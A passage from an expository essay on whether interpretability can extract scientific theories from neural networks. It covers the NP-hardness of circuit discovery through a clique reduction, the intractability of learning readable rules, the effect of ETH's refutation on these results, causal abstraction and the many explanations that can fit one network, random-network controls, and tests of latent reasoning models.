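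Without the limit u, the whole network would always be a correct answer, and nobody would learn anything from it. The problems are only to decide whether a small circuit exists, because that is easier than finding one. A researcher who could find the smallest circuit could count its units and compare the total with u, so if the yes-or-no question is hard, finding the smallest circuit is at least as hard.

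Adolfi and colleagues proved that both problems are NP-hard. One of their proofs turns any graph into a network in which a small enough sufficient circuit corresponds exactly to a clique in the graph.

### Turning a graph into a network

The network has one input unit, one unit for each vertex of the graph, one for each edge, and one output unit. The input unit feeds every vertex unit. Each vertex unit feeds the units for the edges that end at that vertex, and every edge unit feeds the output unit. These connections have weight 1, and all other connections have weight 0.

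Each edge unit has a bias of −1, so it is active only if both of its vertex units are. To test whether the graph has a clique of size k, the output unit has a bias of −(k(k − 1)/2 − 1). It outputs 1 if its total is above zero and 0 otherwise. The output is therefore 1 only if at least k(k − 1)/2 edge units are active, which is the number of pairs that k vertices form.

For example, a graph with four vertices, A, B, C and D, and every edge except AD has five edges, so its network has 4 + 5 + 2 = 11 units. To look for a clique of size 3, the network uses an output unit with a bias of −2. When the input is 1, each vertex unit has the value 1 and each edge unit has the value 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The output unit's total is 5 − 2 = 3, so the network outputs 1.

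A sufficient circuit must also output 1. If we keep only the input, A, B, C, AB, AC, BC and the output, the three edge units are still active, so the total is 3 − 2 = 1 and the output is 1. This circuit has 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 units, and A, B and C form a clique.

A circuit of eight units can work only if its vertices form a clique. It needs the input, the output and at least three active edge units, which leaves room for only three vertex units. Three vertices can have at most three edges among them, so all three edges must be present. A circuit with A, B and D fails, for instance, because it can activate only the edge units AB and BD, and 2 − 2 is not above zero.

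Without the edge BC, the graph no longer has a clique of size 3. The network now has ten units and still outputs 1, since 4 − 2 = 2. But any three of the remaining edges touch all four vertices, so the smallest sufficient circuit has 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 units. A researcher who finds out whether eight units are enough therefore learns whether the graph has a clique of size 3.

The same recipe works for any graph and any k. (A graph with fewer than k(k − 1)/2 edges has no clique of size k, so it needs no network.) If the 1,000 people at the conference include 50,000 pairs who know each other, the network has 51,002 units. Ten of the people all know one another exactly when the network has a sufficient circuit with 45 + 10 + 2 = 57 units. Writing down the network takes little time, so a fast method for finding the smallest circuit would be a fast method for CLIQUE, and therefore for every problem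 in NP.

### Small circuits and approximate answers

Circuit finding could be NP-hard and still be hard only for networks with many layers or complicated weights, or only when the circuit itself is large. Adolfi and colleagues rule this out too, assuming FPT ≠ W[1]. The network in the example has only four layers, one input, one output and weights of 0 and 1. The output unit's bias and the size of the circuit depend only on k. An algorithm whose running time exploded only as these quantities grew would therefore solve CLIQUE fast enough to imply FPT = W[1].

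The result about circuit size matters most for interpretability, because people hope to find small circuits in large networks. For any fixed circuit size, trying every circuit of that size takes polynomial time in the size of the network. But a network of 10,000 units has about 2.5 × 10²⁷ subsets of eight units, and a computer that tested a billion of them each second would need almost 80 billion years. The theorem makes it unlikely that anyone will find a method whose running time grows as the same power of the network's size for every circuit size.

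Limiting the total number of units does make the problem fixed-parameter tractable, because one can then try every subset of them. This helps with very small networks. Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths (2024) report in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* that a network with just 32 units predicted people's choices better than existing theories did. Such a network has about 4.3 billion subsets of units, few enough for a computer to check them all.

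Researchers might also settle for a circuit that is nearly the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues considered several versions of this idea, including two that are impossible if P ≠ NP. In one, a polynomial-time algorithm finds a circuit that exceeds the minimum size by no more than whatever percentage the user picks, such as 10% or 1%. In the other, the algorithm always finds a circuit within a fixed number of units, d, of the minimum.

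To rule out the second version, the proof uses d + 1 linked copies of part of the clique network. If the algorithm's circuit contained at least one unnecessary unit in every copy, it would be at least d + 1 units too large. Since the algorithm is never off by more than d, it must have solved at least one copy exactly, and that copy gives the answer to the CLIQUE problem.

The last group consists of algorithms that use randomness or make occasional mistakes. Some are always fast and wrong in only a small number of cases, some are always fast and probably right, and others are always right and probably fast. Adolfi and colleagues rule these out too, but only by assuming further conjectures that most theorists accept.

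These theorems are strong, but less so than the word "inapproximable" might suggest, because they do not rule out some algorithms that a scientist might be quite happy with. The result about percentages does not rule out an algorithm that always finds a circuit at most twice the minimum size. VERTEX COVER, the problem used to prove this result, has a simple algorithm with the same guarantee. The result about mistakes does not rule out an algorithm that fails on 1% of networks, because 1% of all possible networks of a given size is still an enormous number.

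### Which questions are tractable

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, examined many more questions. Some correspond to standard experiments, such as ablation (setting some units to zero) and patching (copying units' values from a run on one input into a run on another). The table lists some of their results.

| Question | For one input or a given set | For all inputs |
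|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most u units? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many such circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Can ablating at most u units change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can patching at most u units produce a chosen output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do some u units include a member of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
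| Does the output survive the loss of any k units from a set H? | coNP-complete, but manageable if H is small | coNP-hard, but manageable if H and the number of input units are small |
| Which units respond strongly to these inputs and weakly to those? | In P | Open |
| Which sufficient circuit has at least one known breaking point? | In P | Open |

In practice, the contrast between the columns means that checking that a circuit works for one input takes a single run, while checking it for all inputs may require trying an exponential number of them. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit seems faithful to a network on the researchers' test data but behaves differently on other inputs.

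One of the oldest questions in the field, whether a network has units that respond to a particular concept, is tractable. To find units for plural subjects, a researcher collects sentences with and without plural subjects, then checks whether each unit's value is above a threshold for every sentence in the first group and below it for every sentence in the second. The work grows only with the number of units times the number of sentences. If a language model had the ideal c-command unit that Futrell and Mahowald imagine, computational complexity would not prevent researchers who already had the concept from finding the unit.

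The last row of the table describes what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit. It gives the right output, and the researcher knows at least one unit whose removal would break it, though other units may be superfluous. Such a circuit is easy to find by removing units from the network one at a time. The whole network gives the right output and an empty one does not, so at some step removing a unit must make the output wrong, and the circuit just before that step is quasi-minimal.

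The result depends on the order of removal. In the 11-unit network, suppose a researcher first removes the unit for edge BC. The output is still 1. Removing A next also deactivates AB and AC, and the output becomes 0. The researcher has found a quasi-minimal circuit of ten units with A as its breaking point. But the same network has a sufficient circuit of eight units, which the researcher would have found by removing D, BD and CD first.

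Existing software works in a similar way. Conmy and colleagues published an algorithm in 2023 that goes through a network's components one at a time and removes each component whose removal has little effect on the network's behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that it sometimes gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits.

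They also point out that an NP-complete question may still be solvable in practice. It can be translated into the satisfiability problem (SAT), which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the whole formula true. SAT is NP-complete too, but engineers have spent decades writing programs that solve many practical cases. Similar programs might find small circuits for a single input, though no one can guarantee they will always be fast.

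### From an accurate predictor to a readable theory

A circuit would explain part of a network, but psychologists who study choice usually care more about a theory of choice. Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths argue that getting such a theory from an accurate network can also be intractable. Their argument comes from learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much data and computation it takes to learn a rule from examples.

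Learning can be proper or improper. In both cases, someone's choices follow an unknown rule from a known family, and the learner has to predict further choices accurately. In proper learning, the learner's answer must be a rule from that family. In improper learning, the answer can take any form that a computer can evaluate quickly, such as a large neural network. If the family consists of rules that psychologists can read, proper learning produces an explanation of a sort, whereas improper learning may produce only predictions.

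Their main example is a family of simple rules for deciding whether to choose an option, such as a car. Some of the car's features count and others do not, and the person chooses it if it has at least b of the features that count. In symbols, with zᵢ equal to 1 if the car has feature i, the rule is

a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + a_d z_d ≥ b

where every aᵢ is either 0 or 1. To understand someone's choices, one reads off which features have a 1.

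Finding a rule of this form that fits the data is NP-hard. With 50 features, about 10¹⁵ sets of features might matter. But if the coefficients can be any real numbers, linear programming, a standard method, finds a fitting rule in polynomial time. Given enough data, that rule also predicts new choices well.

For example, suppose a person buys a car exactly when it is both electric and cheap. The readable rule is "electric + cheap ≥ 2". Linear programming might return this one:

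0.9·electric + 0.05·white + 1.1·cheap ≥ 1.8

Both rules give the same answer for every car, since they agree on all eight combinations of features. With three features, it is easy to convert the second rule into the first. But if a method could do this quickly for any number of features, we could learn the readable rule quickly by finding the second rule with linear programming and then converting it. Learning the readable rule is NP-hard, so there is probably no such method.

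This comes closer to the idea of a latent theory than the results about circuits do. The short, readable rule exists and predicts exactly what the opaque rule predicts, but finding it may be infeasible. Reichman and colleagues list other obstacles of the same kind. Deciding whether a classifier below a fixed size can fit a given dataset is NP-hard. For some kinds of network, even finding out whether the network ever outputs anything but zero is intractable. Certifying that a network is monotone is also notoriously hard. In a model of choice, monotonicity might mean that raising a prize never makes a gamble less attractive.

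However, the argument applies to families of rules that someone has chosen in advance, and not all families are hard. Reichman and colleagues mention exponential discounting, the theory that a reward loses a fixed proportion of its value with each period of delay. Efficient algorithms exist for fitting it to people's choices. They conclude that getting an explanation as well as good predictions will probably take more computation than getting the predictions alone, but they do not advise psychologists to give up on machine learning.

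### What the proofs assume

The main theorems about circuits assume P ≠ NP, a conjecture that still stands. The theorems about limited depth, weights and circuit size assume FPT ≠ W[1], which lost an important source of support in October 2026.

The support came from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which the formula is a list of conditions on at most three variables each. According to ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. If ETH were true, FPT and W[1] would have to be different. But OpenAI and then Anthropic published algorithms that refute it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the new running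 time as a polynomial times

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but the improvement is small in practice. For a formula with a million variables, the exponent is still about 700,000, using natural logarithms and ignoring the constant hidden in the O.

Fortnow notes that the failure of ETH does not make its consequences false. One consequence he lists is that no algorithm can find a clique of size k in f(k)·n^o(k) steps, where o(k) is anything that grows more slowly than k. This claim is stronger than FPT ≠ W[1], and it is now unsupported but not refuted.

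Molter explains that the new algorithms also refute a version of ETH equivalent to the statement that FPT differs from M[1], a class that lies inside W[1]. FPT and M[1] are therefore the same class. But W[1] may still contain problems that are not in M[1], and CLIQUE may be one of them. Molter continues to assume that FPT ≠ W[1]. Another hypothesis, about cliques in graphs whose vertices form a square grid, would also imply FPT ≠ W[1], and the new algorithms do not refute either statement. Because this hypothesis is also unproved, it gives weaker support than ETH seemed to give before October.

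The refutation also doesn't provide a fast way to find circuits. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that it leads to subexponential algorithms for VERTEX COVER, one of the two problems that Adolfi and colleagues reduced to circuit finding. But their reduction turns VERTEX COVER problems into circuit problems, not the reverse, so a faster method for VERTEX COVER doesn't carry over to circuit finding. Translating a circuit problem into 3-SAT and using the new algorithm there might help, depending on how many variables the translation needs. Fortnow says that translating the travelling salesman problem takes too many variables for the new algorithm to be useful.

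P ≠ NP implies only that circuit finding takes more than polynomial time, which could still be fairly fast. A stronger lower bound requires a stronger assumption. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) recommend the Satisfiability Hypothesis from 1990, which the new algorithms do not refute. It is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99.

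Their method also applies to neural networks, which they do not discuss. One can turn a 3-SAT formula into a VERTEX COVER problem, and that problem into a network whose number of units is at most a constant times the size of the formula. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true, finding the smallest sufficient circuit in a network of N units takes more than 2^(N^0.99) steps in the worst case. The problem therefore looks almost as hard as it did before the loss of ETH.

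### Whether the proofs apply to trained networks

A theorist designed the clique network, rather than training it, so that finding its smallest circuit would be hard, and it has no use outside the proof. Networks that have learned English might have a much more orderly structure. SAT shows a similar difference, since the formulas engineers meet in practice are often far easier to solve than the worst ones.

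Adolfi and colleagues reply that researchers know too little about the structure of trained networks to assume that it makes these questions easier. They study the worst case because it shows which questions can be answered without such assumptions. They accept that trained networks might be easier, for example because they contain many redundant circuits, so that a search is more likely to find one. Several circuits might then explain the same behaviour equally well. But they think the evidence so far suggests that trained networks are not easier, because current methods often disagree with one another and find circuits that are not faithful to the network.

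That evidence is suggestive at best. Two methods may disagree because the problem is intractable, or because they define a circuit differently, as when one sets the excluded units to zero and the other gives them their average values. To test whether intractability causes the disagreement, researchers could find the smallest circuits in small trained networks by exhaustive search, then measure how far the faster methods fall short as the networks grow.

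Another objection is that researchers may not need the smallest circuit. A linguist who wanted to know how a network handles agreement would be happy with a circuit of 60 units, even if one with 57 existed. Adolfi and colleagues largely agree with the critics on this point. They suggest replacing intractable problems with more modest ones, such as finding quasi-minimal circuits. But a quasi-minimal circuit may be nearly as large as the whole network, as the ten-unit circuit in the example is. A useful method would need some assurance that its circuits are reasonably small, and it is unclear from the theorems how much assurance is possible.

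Researchers who build interpretability tools often rely on heuristics, methods that usually work but come with no guarantee. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes one called CircuitLasso, whose running time grows roughly with the square of the number of places it examines in the network. Adolfi and colleagues do not deny that heuristics can be useful, but they object that people don't know which problem a given heuristic solves and so cannot tell when to trust it. They add that there are limits to how well any heuristic can do on an intractable problem. If P ≠ NP, CircuitLasso cannot find the smallest circuit in every network, but its speed doesn't show how good its circuits are in the networks people care about.

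The theorems also apply most directly to simple multilayer networks, which transformers contain along with other components. Adolfi and colleagues say their results carry over to some extent to finding circuits of individual units in transformers. A more general architecture is unlikely to make the worst cases easier, so this weakness is minor compared with the uncertainty about trained networks.

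### Whether there is a shortcut "in there"

Adolfi and colleagues (2024) apply these results to Piantadosi's claim that a theory is "certainly in there". They write that if the results hold more generally, "there exist no such shortcuts 'in there'", and any insights inside networks could be as hard to discover as those outside. They also leave open whether networks contain any insights.

The results do refute one argument for optimism, that full access to a network is enough to answer questions about it efficiently. We can see every part of the clique network and run any experiment on it quickly, but finding its smallest circuit is still NP-hard.

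The broader conclusion doesn't follow, mainly because a circuit is not a domain theory. Hardness would carry over from circuits to theories only if anyone who could extract a theory could also find the smallest circuit, and Adolfi and colleagues do not show this. A linguist could write a grammar from a network's judgements alone, as with the lookup table. Another could guess an algorithm and test whether the network follows it, which is often much easier than searching through all possible circuits. A researcher who found a small circuit for agreement would still have to work out what it computes, and whether that is a fact about English or about the network.

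Proving that extraction is intractable requires a definition of extraction precise enough for a reduction. Reichman and colleagues give one for a single simple family of rules, so their result applies only to that family. No one has an equivalent definition for "a theory of language".

Adolfi and colleagues cite work that finds similar barriers in experiments on brains and in ordinary theorising, and they infer that networks may offer no shortcut. But two problems can both be NP-hard even if one is much easier in the cases that scientists face. A researcher can run a million ablations on a network in the time it takes to recruit a few dozen volunteers. That speed may not be enough to find the smallest circuit in a large network, but it may still help someone discover a theory.

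## Whether a network determines a single explanation

Anyone who says that "the theory" is in a network assumes that the network contains only one. Different algorithms can give the same outputs, so we can't tell from outputs alone which algorithm a network follows. Researchers hope to find out by changing activations inside the network and observing the effects. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits this evidence and meets the researchers' criteria. In the networks that people have checked most thoroughly, many explanations usually do.

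### Testing an algorithm with swaps

There is more than one way to add three whole numbers a, b and c. A left-first algorithm adds the first two numbers and then the third:

- S = a + b
- Y = S + c

A right-first algorithm starts with the last two:

- T = b + c
- Y = a + T

The two algorithms always give the same answer. A network could have hidden units h1 = ReLU(a + b) and h2 = ReLU(c) and output y = h1 + h2. We will call it the merging network because h1 merges two of the inputs. ReLU changes nothing here as long as none of the numbers is negative.

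The merging network seems to follow the left-first algorithm, and causal abstraction makes that claim precise. As Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) explain in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changes to the algorithm have the same effects as the corresponding changes to the network. A researcher can test this in four steps:

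1. Write the algorithm as a set of variables, with a rule for how each depends on the others.
2. Assign each variable its own group of units, with a map from their activations to the variable's values. Here S goes with h1, and the value of S is simply the activation of h1.
3. Choose two inputs, a base and a source. Run the algorithm on the source and note the value of S. Then run it on the base, but replace S with the value from the source. Do the same in the network with h1.
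4. Compare the two outputs.

Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 6, 9). On the source, S is 10, so after the swap the left-first algorithm gives 10 + 3 = 13. In the network, h1 is also 10 on the source, and the output after the swap is 13 too. The two match for every other pair of inputs as well. In symbols, the requirement is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where Lᵢ is the network after a change i, H_ω(i) is the algorithm after the corresponding change, and τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables.

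The right-first algorithm fails. Swapping T should give 1 + 15 = 16, but swapping h1 gives 13, swapping h2 gives 12, and swapping both gives 19. A different map wouldn't help, because the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) have different values of T (5 and 4) but produce the same hidden activations, so T can't be computed from the hidden layer.

For larger networks, researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the fraction of base and source pairs on which the two outputs agree. They estimate it from a sample of pairs.

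### One network, many algorithms

The test worked well on the merging network, but it can't single out one algorithm for a slightly different network. Suppose the hidden units copy the inputs, so that h1 = a, h2 = b, h3 = c and y = h1 + h2 + h3. We can assign S to h1 and h2 together, with the map S = h1 + h2. Swapping both units gives 4 + 6 + 3 = 13, as the left-first algorithm predicts. But we can also assign T to h2 and h3. Swapping those gives 1 + 6 + 9 = 16, as the right-first algorithm predicts. Both algorithms pass for every pair of inputs, although they add different numbers first.

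It seems right to object that the copying network adds neither pair first, since none of its hidden units holds the sum of two numbers. The researcher's map does the adding, and the test doesn't penalise the map for it.

Researchers often allow maps that do more than group units. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Experimenters could not find groups of units that corresponded to the two checks, but they found a correspondence after rotating the layer's coordinates so that each new coordinate was a weighted mixture of units. Training tends to spread information across units in this way, which is a good reason to allow such maps.

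Changing coordinates also lets in more algorithms. One can describe the copying network's hidden layer by h1 − h2, h2 and h3 without losing any information. Then this odd way of adding three numbers passes too:

- D = a − b
- Y = D + 2b + c

With the same base and source, D is −2 on the source, so the algorithm gives −2 + 4 + 3 = 5. In the network, h2 and h3 keep their values of 2 and 3, and h1 must become 0 to make h1 − h2 equal −2, so the output is also 5. Algorithms that start with a − 2b, a − 3b and so on pass in the same way, so infinitely many algorithms pass.

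### Counting the explanations of small networks

A copying network is contrived, and trained networks might each have a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logic gates such as XOR, using networks small enough that they could check candidate explanations exhaustively. Their first example had two hidden layers of three units each.

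They tried both of the usual approaches. One is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They ran every possible sub-network on its own and kept those that reproduced the full network's answers perfectly. Then they tried to label each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, with a threshold separating the activations that count as 0 from those that count as 1. A labelling was valid if every gate was consistent with the gates feeding into it. In this network, which has six hidden units, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly and had an average of about 536 valid labellings each, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

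The other way is to start with an algorithm and use swaps to look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms by hand on this network. Both got perfect scores, and between them they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit labellings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches between an algorithm and a set of units rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such match, and none had exactly one circuit labelling. The labelling counts are underestimates because the search skipped circuits that kept most of the network.

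These totals make the explanations look more varied than they are. For one XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list the four formulas for XOR, out of 56, that passed the swap test. One amounts to "at least one input is on, and not both", and another to "it is false that both are on or neither is". These two use the same units and differ only in which activations they call 0 and which 1. The other two add a redundant step. It would be reasonable to say that this network has one algorithm, described in four ways.

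The explanations disagree more about location. In the same network, two different units can each play the part of "at least one input is on", and swapping either one gives a perfect score. Some labellings also differ in ways that a better vocabulary would remove. One unit is most active when both inputs are off, less active when one is on, and least active when both are on. Depending on where a researcher puts the threshold, the unit computes "neither is on" or "not both are on". A researcher who could describe the unit as counting the inputs that are on, as h1 does in the hand-made XOR network, would not have to choose between these labels.

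There is no evidence yet that size alone makes explanations unique, though nobody can count all the explanations for a language model. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they went from one gate to four, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but adding more gates made no clear difference. They also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. In its last few layers, they found 3,209 circuits that worked perfectly. Each can be joined to all the earlier layers, so the complete network has at least that many.

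### If the map can be anything

Philosophers faced a version of this problem long before interpretability research. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, then almost any object performs almost any computation. David Chalmers, among others, replied that the mapping must also preserve the causal relations among the object's parts. Causal abstraction includes this requirement, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that it isn't enough to solve the problem (*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, 2025).

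Their theorem allows any reversible map from a layer's activations to new coordinates, however complicated. It has five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
2. No layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible output would result from some setting of the activations.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a place of its own in the right order, with something to spare in every layer.
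5. The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, every algorithm that solves the same task is a causal abstraction of the network, at least for swaps that use values from real inputs. This result does not apply to the merging network, because it breaks the second condition. Sutter and colleagues argue that the conditions are mild for language models. They prove, for instance, that a transformer with random weights almost certainly satisfies the second condition, if one ignores rounding.

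The proof builds the map to fit the algorithm. The inputs can be listed, so the activation patterns they produce can be too, but a layer's possible activations are too many to list. This leaves room to give each pattern a code in which each coordinate alone identifies the whole pattern. A swap mixes coordinates from different codes, which typically gives a code that no ordinary input produces. The map can be chosen to send this new code to activations from which the rest of the network gives the output the algorithm requires. The third condition guarantees that such activations exist.

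Such a map has to include the right response to every possible swap, much like an enormous lookup table. Sutter and colleagues themselves call it an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem covers only algorithms that give the same answers as the network, so it doesn't let anyone find a chess program in a pocket calculator. But it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use causal abstraction to settle a dispute about grammar. A network that judged sentences perfectly would contain both Chomsky's rules and those of any rival grammar that made the same judgements, provided both fitted inside it.

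### Finding algorithms in untrained networks

Proving that a map exists does not guarantee that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to serve as maps and tested them on swaps not used in training. On the task of comparing two pairs, the most complex maps scored over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing, even when the network under study had random weights.

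They also used texts such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". They searched Pythia language models of several sizes for an algorithm that checks whether the giver is the first or second person named and then outputs the other name. With complex maps, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size perfectly. It also matched small models that never learned the task, though the match was worse after full training. These models break the theorem's fifth condition, so the experiments show that the problem also arises in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

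With rotations, by contrast, scores rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability at the task, and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify the intuition that researchers should allow only linear maps such as rotations. Some networks store information in other ways. For example, Geiger and colleagues mention small networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, which encode a symbol's position by the size of its contribution to the activations. They knew of no comparable case in a large pretrained language model. Sutter and colleagues call the choice of maps a dilemma, because researchers who allow only linear maps may miss what a network does, while those who allow any map will find whatever they look for.

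One more experiment suggests a solution. In the main tests, the data for training the map and the data for testing it contained the same names. When Sutter and colleagues tested with different names, the complex map failed on the untrained model but still scored perfectly on the trained one, where a linear map also did fairly well. The map for the untrained model had apparently depended on the particular names, while the trained model had something that also worked for new ones.

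### Choosing explanations by how they generalise

Geiger and colleagues reply to the theorem by appealing to generalisation. They accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some map makes the swaps match, however contrived the map. Anyone with such a map can control the network according to the algorithm. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation, because people almost always want an explanation to cover more than a fixed list of inputs and outputs, such as what the system will do with new inputs or after more training.

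Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who can tell whether two pairs are alike, one of shapes and one of faces. If the child has learned to check each pair and compare the results, we would expect the child to succeed with arrows pointing up and down too. An explanation that uses the system's own way of representing "same" should support this prediction, whereas a contrived map gives no reason to expect anything about arrows. They also cite Huang and others, who used only linear maps and found that locating an algorithm's variables helped predict how a model would handle altered versions of a task, such as prices in an unfamiliar currency.

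This works well against the untrained language model, whose apparent algorithm disappeared when the names changed. It helps less with the copying network, where the left-first, right-first and subtract-first algorithms all predict the result of every swap, even for numbers nobody has tried. Generalisation rules out maps that have memorised their examples, but it cannot distinguish between explanations that generalise equally well. One could prefer the simplest explanation, that the network adds all three numbers at once. That seems sensible here, but Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their trained networks, and they doubt that one extra unit is enough reason to reject a completely different account.

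Generalisation also depends on what someone wants to predict. A map that works only for English names might satisfy an engineer who monitors English text but be useless to a psychologist studying how people track who did what. Geiger and colleagues accept this, and expect the right restrictions on maps to differ between brains and artificial networks and from task to task. The best explanation therefore depends on the purpose, but whether an explanation serves a given purpose is a matter of fact, as it is with efficient querying. Linguists who hope for a latent theory have an unusually demanding purpose, because they want the theory to hold for untested constructions, including some that are rare or absent in the training text.

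### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem, because many of its methods give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

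The paper's own example uses BERT with randomised weights, so it has learned nothing. A probe trained on its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews could still tell positive sentences from negative ones better than chance. This can happen because a random network scrambles its input without necessarily destroying the information in it, and the probe learns to use that information. It would be a mistake to conclude that the network computes sentiment.

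The first remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network and check whether the trained one does better. If the trained network beats all of 20 randomised copies, the probability of this by luck is at most 1 in 21, just under 5%. Researchers can also scramble only some layers, or use a half-trained version, to test more specific claims. Most of these comparisons take little compute. They would have exposed the problem with the algorithm that Sutter and colleagues found in untrained models.

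They would not catch everything. Randomised copies of the copying network would mostly fail to add, so the left-first and right-first algorithms would both pass the comparison. The paper recognises this and treats ties between explanations as the deeper problem. It recommends that researchers state three things in advance: which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. The average error of an explanation e is

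L(e) = E[D(true answer to q, answer that e gives to q)]

where q is a question drawn from the chosen set, D measures how far apart the two answers are, and E stands for the average over questions. If one explanation has a lower error than all the others, it is identifiable for that task. If several tie for the lowest error, researchers should report all of them instead of whichever one their method happened to find.

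In the merging network, both ways of adding have zero error if the questions are only about its outputs. If the questions also include swaps of the hidden units, only the left-first algorithm has zero error. Asking more questions can therefore break a tie, but dropping questions never breaks a tie between explanations that answer all of them perfectly. The paper doesn't specify which questions to ask, and a researcher could still choose a task that favours a pet theory, though readers could at least see that choice.

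An explanation found in a random network can be genuine. Méloux and colleagues came across untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate correctly, so there was something to explain. These networks too had several explanations. They are evidence that explanations are not unique, which is a different problem from finding a mechanism where there is none.

### Patterns and causes in latent reasoning models

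A 2026 experiment shows how much a comparison with controls can change an interpretation. Latent reasoning models are language models that carry out intermediate steps as lists of numbers, called latent thoughts, instead of words. Earlier researchers had decoded these thoughts and reported what looked like reasoning. One model, Coconut, seemed to explore several paths through a graph at once and gradually settle on the right one. Another, CODI, seemed to use its thoughts as a scratchpad for arithmetic.

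Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found the same patterns and also found them in models that lacked the mechanism supposed to produce them. Coconut feeds each latent thought back in as the next input. A control model with the same training schedule used fixed, learned filler tokens instead, and it showed the same apparent search through the graph. In arithmetic, correct intermediate results appeared more often in the control's thoughts than in CODI's, yet the control solved only 26% of the problems, while CODI solved 42%.

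Removing the thoughts gave a clearer picture of what they did:

| Model | Graph task, with thoughts | Graph task, without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control with filler tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut's thoughts therefore looked like a search on a graph task it could do without them. Changing the thoughts could still affect its answers, some of which changed when Aswal and colleagues greatly amplified certain directions in them. A model may use its thoughts when they are present and reach the answer another way when they are removed.

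The models were small, and each had been trained on a single task, so larger ones may behave differently. Aswal and colleagues also warn that the result of an intervention can fit more than one mechanism. Their method can rule out an explanation by showing that a pattern has no effect, but it can't show that the remaining explanation is the only one.

### Is it a problem to have several explanations?

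Scientists often accept more than one explanation of the same thing. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, which has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian formulation. The two start from different quantities but make identical predictions. Physicists can translate one into the other and use whichever is more convenient. The four formulas for XOR can likewise be translated into one another. If this were true of all the explanations of a network, speaking of "the" explanation would be harmless.

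Redundancy is also harmless, as long as people report it. Networks often contain several routes that are each sufficient for the same behaviour, so when researchers disable one, another compensates. Two circuits that each compute agreement may both be present, and a full account would include both. It is a mistake to find one and call it "the circuit", though Méloux and colleagues point out that researchers often write this way.

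A tie between explanations is more troubling when they differ on something people want to know. Suppose two explanations of a language model fit every test so far, but in one the model makes verbs agree with the first noun, and in the other it makes them agree with the subject. Scientists often face ties like this, and they usually look for a case where the explanations predict different results. Running such a case on a network takes only a moment.

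Sometimes no test will help, because the question has no answer. The copying network adds neither pair of numbers first, so no test can show which pair it starts with. This would disappoint a psychologist who wanted to know the order of the steps, but someone looking for a theory of addition would lose nothing, because the left-first and right-first algorithms always give the same sum. Both algorithms work because of a law of arithmetic, that the grouping of the numbers doesn't affect their sum.

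The same could be true of language. Several parsing algorithms might fit a model equally well and all follow the same grammar. A linguist could then extract that grammar without knowing which algorithm the model used. If the algorithms followed different grammars that classified every sentence the same way, linguists could not use the model to determine which grammar was right. Linguists already have this problem with human speakers, whose judgements can also fit more than one grammar.

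## Attempts to extract theories from trained networks

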